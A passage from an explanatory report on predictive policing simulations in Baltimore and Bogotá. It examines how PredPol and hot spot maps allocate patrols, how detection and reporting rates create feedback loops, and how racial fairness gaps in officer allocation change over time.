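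The 40% reporting rate is an average of national rates, weighted by Baltimore's mix of crimes, and it applies to every neighborhood and every type of crime. The simulation therefore does not test the effect of uneven reporting. With 60 burglaries in Tract A and 40 in Tract B, a uniform rate of 40% leaves about 24 and 16 reported, so Tract A still appears to have 50% more. An appendix gives results for uniform rates of 20% and 60%.

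The study tests the feedback loop from police-discovered crime, with and without victims' reports to dilute it. In the simulation, one officer in a neighborhood has a 50% chance of detecting any crime there that day, and each additional officer halves the chance of missing it. The probability of detection with *k* officers is therefore 1 − 0.5^*k*, which is 75% for two officers and 94% for four. Patrols make the records uneven even when victims report at the same rate everywhere. If victims report 40% of crimes, about 85% of the crimes in a neighborhood with two officers will enter the data, compared with 40% in a neighborhood with none.

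A 50% chance is far too high for most crimes. In the English survey behind the Manchester simulation, police had witnessed or discovered fewer than 5% of the crimes they knew about. The loop is therefore probably much stronger in simulated Baltimore than it would be in a real city for burglary or theft.

### Fairness and accuracy in the Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected. Their two measures of fairness between racial groups compare the average Black neighborhood with the average White one. A neighborhood counts as Black if Black residents are its largest group. The first compares shares of the city's officers. The second compares the ratio of a neighborhood's share of officers to its share of crimes, which is 2 for a neighborhood with 2% of the officers and 1% of the crimes. Two more measures use the Gini coefficient,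 best known as a measure of income inequality, to show how unequally officers are spread over all neighborhoods, regardless of race.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios. It had the smallest racial gap in officers in five scenarios and the smallest gap in officers relative to crime in six. But its advantages were modest. Across all the reporting rates tested, it detected about 5% more crimes than the map of the past year and 28% more than the map of the past month. The racial gap in officers relative to crime was 10% smaller than under the past-year map and 5% smaller than under the past-month map.

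PredPol also became less equal in more scenarios than the other methods:

| Gap that widened over the 300 days | PredPol | Past-month map | Past-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between all neighborhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Black and White neighborhoods, officers | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Black and White neighborhoods, officers relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

By the last day, the map of the past year was the most accurate method in six scenarios. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol might do worse than hot spot policing in a longer simulation. They stopped theirs at 300 days because a changing pattern of crime would make it hard to tell what was causing the shifts.

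Methods that spread officers more evenly over the city's neighborhoods also detected more crimes. This seems to contradict the Indianapolis study by Mohler and colleagues, in which equal patrols for racial groups reduced accuracy. But the higher detection may follow largely from the detection formula. Under that formula, four officers in one neighborhood detect 94% of its crimes, while one officer in each of four neighborhoods with equal numbers of crimes detects 50%, which is more than twice as many crimes in total. The racial gaps had no such relation to accuracy.

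### Patrols drifting toward White neighborhoods

Black neighborhoods received more officers on average in most of the simulations. Over time, PredPol's patrols generally shifted toward Black neighborhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but toward White neighborhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. With all crimes, the neighborhoods that most often received more officers than their share of crime justified were mostly White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. With the hot spot maps, they were mostly Black.

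Part of the explanation is that thefts and assaults are concentrated in different places, and the loop strengthens whatever concentration is already in the data. White neighborhoods had a substantially larger share of all crimes than of aggravated assaults. This fits Wu's correlations for Baltimore, in which recorded violence was much more closely linked to race than property crime was.

The way the racial gap is defined can also make a steady shift in patrols look like progress. Suppose the average Black neighborhood starts with 0.5% of the officers and the average White one with 0.3%. If patrols shift steadily toward White neighborhoods, the gap falls from 0.2 percentage points to zero and then grows in the other direction. In every scenario where a racial gap narrowed, patrols were not shifting toward the group that started with more police attention. A department that checked the gap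 only once a year could mistake a temporarily small gap for a lasting improvement.

In the study, a neighborhood is over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of crimes in the city's file. If residents of Canton report a larger share of their thefts than residents of Sandtown-Winchester, a mostly Black neighborhood, the file exaggerates Canton's share of crime, and Canton would be even more over-policed than the study shows. If Canton's residents report a smaller share, Canton may not be over-policed. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that their records may already be biased, and suggest using a different reporting rate for each neighborhood as a next step.

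### From Bogotá to American cities

The Bogotá results imply that when software learns only from victims' reports, a neighborhood whose residents report crimes half as often as residents elsewhere must have about twice as much crime to get the same patrols. The software therefore sends too few patrols to neighborhoods with low reporting rates and too many to those with high rates.

Whether people in neighborhoods with low or high reporting rates are worse off depends on what the patrols do. In the Pittsburgh trial, as Akpinar and colleagues recount, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-lasting ones, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. If patrols work like that, people in neighborhoods with low reporting rates are worse off because they lose protection, but if patrols bring many stops and searches, people in neighborhoods with high rates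 are worse off.

The error depends on the ratio between reporting rates, not on their level. Bogotá's victims report far less than Americans do, but a uniformly low rate would not move any hot spots. However, the highest rate among its districts is 2.5 times the lowest. In the 2023 national survey, Black victims' reporting rate for violent crime was only about a third higher than White victims'. If two American neighborhoods differed by that much, the one with the lower rate would need about a third more violence to receive equal patrols. Individual neighborhoods may differ by more than these national averages, but nobody has measured the difference.

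The direction of the error could also vary between American cities. The 2023 rates would shift patrols toward Black neighborhoods. In metropolitan areas with large Black or immigrant populations, where Xie and colleagues found that minority victims reported less than White victims, patrols would shift in the opposite direction. Hispanic neighborhoods could lose protection when they need it more. Under Secure Communities, crime against Hispanic people rose but the number of crimes they reported did not, so software trained on those reports would not have sent extra patrols in response to the increase.

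Other features of the Bogotá simulation may exaggerate the problem. The survey's reporting rates combine all types of crime, and Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's rate is low partly because it has more home burglaries and thefts, which victims often consider minor. Software that forecasts each type of crime separately would avoid that part of the error. The survey also records where victims live, and the simulation treats those places as the scene of the crime. For example, a Usaquén resident whose phone is stolen downtown counts toward Usaquén's reporting rate.

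The simulation also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or reporting. If patrols prevent robberies in a district, fewer will be reported there, so the software may send the officers elsewhere.

Repeating the Bogotá test for an American city would require a large local survey. To measure a reporting rate of 23% to within 5 percentage points, the survey would need about 270 victims in each district, or roughly 2,200 respondents at Bogotá's crime rate. Covering twenty districts would take about 43,000 interviews, 40% of the number of people interviewed for the 2024 national results.
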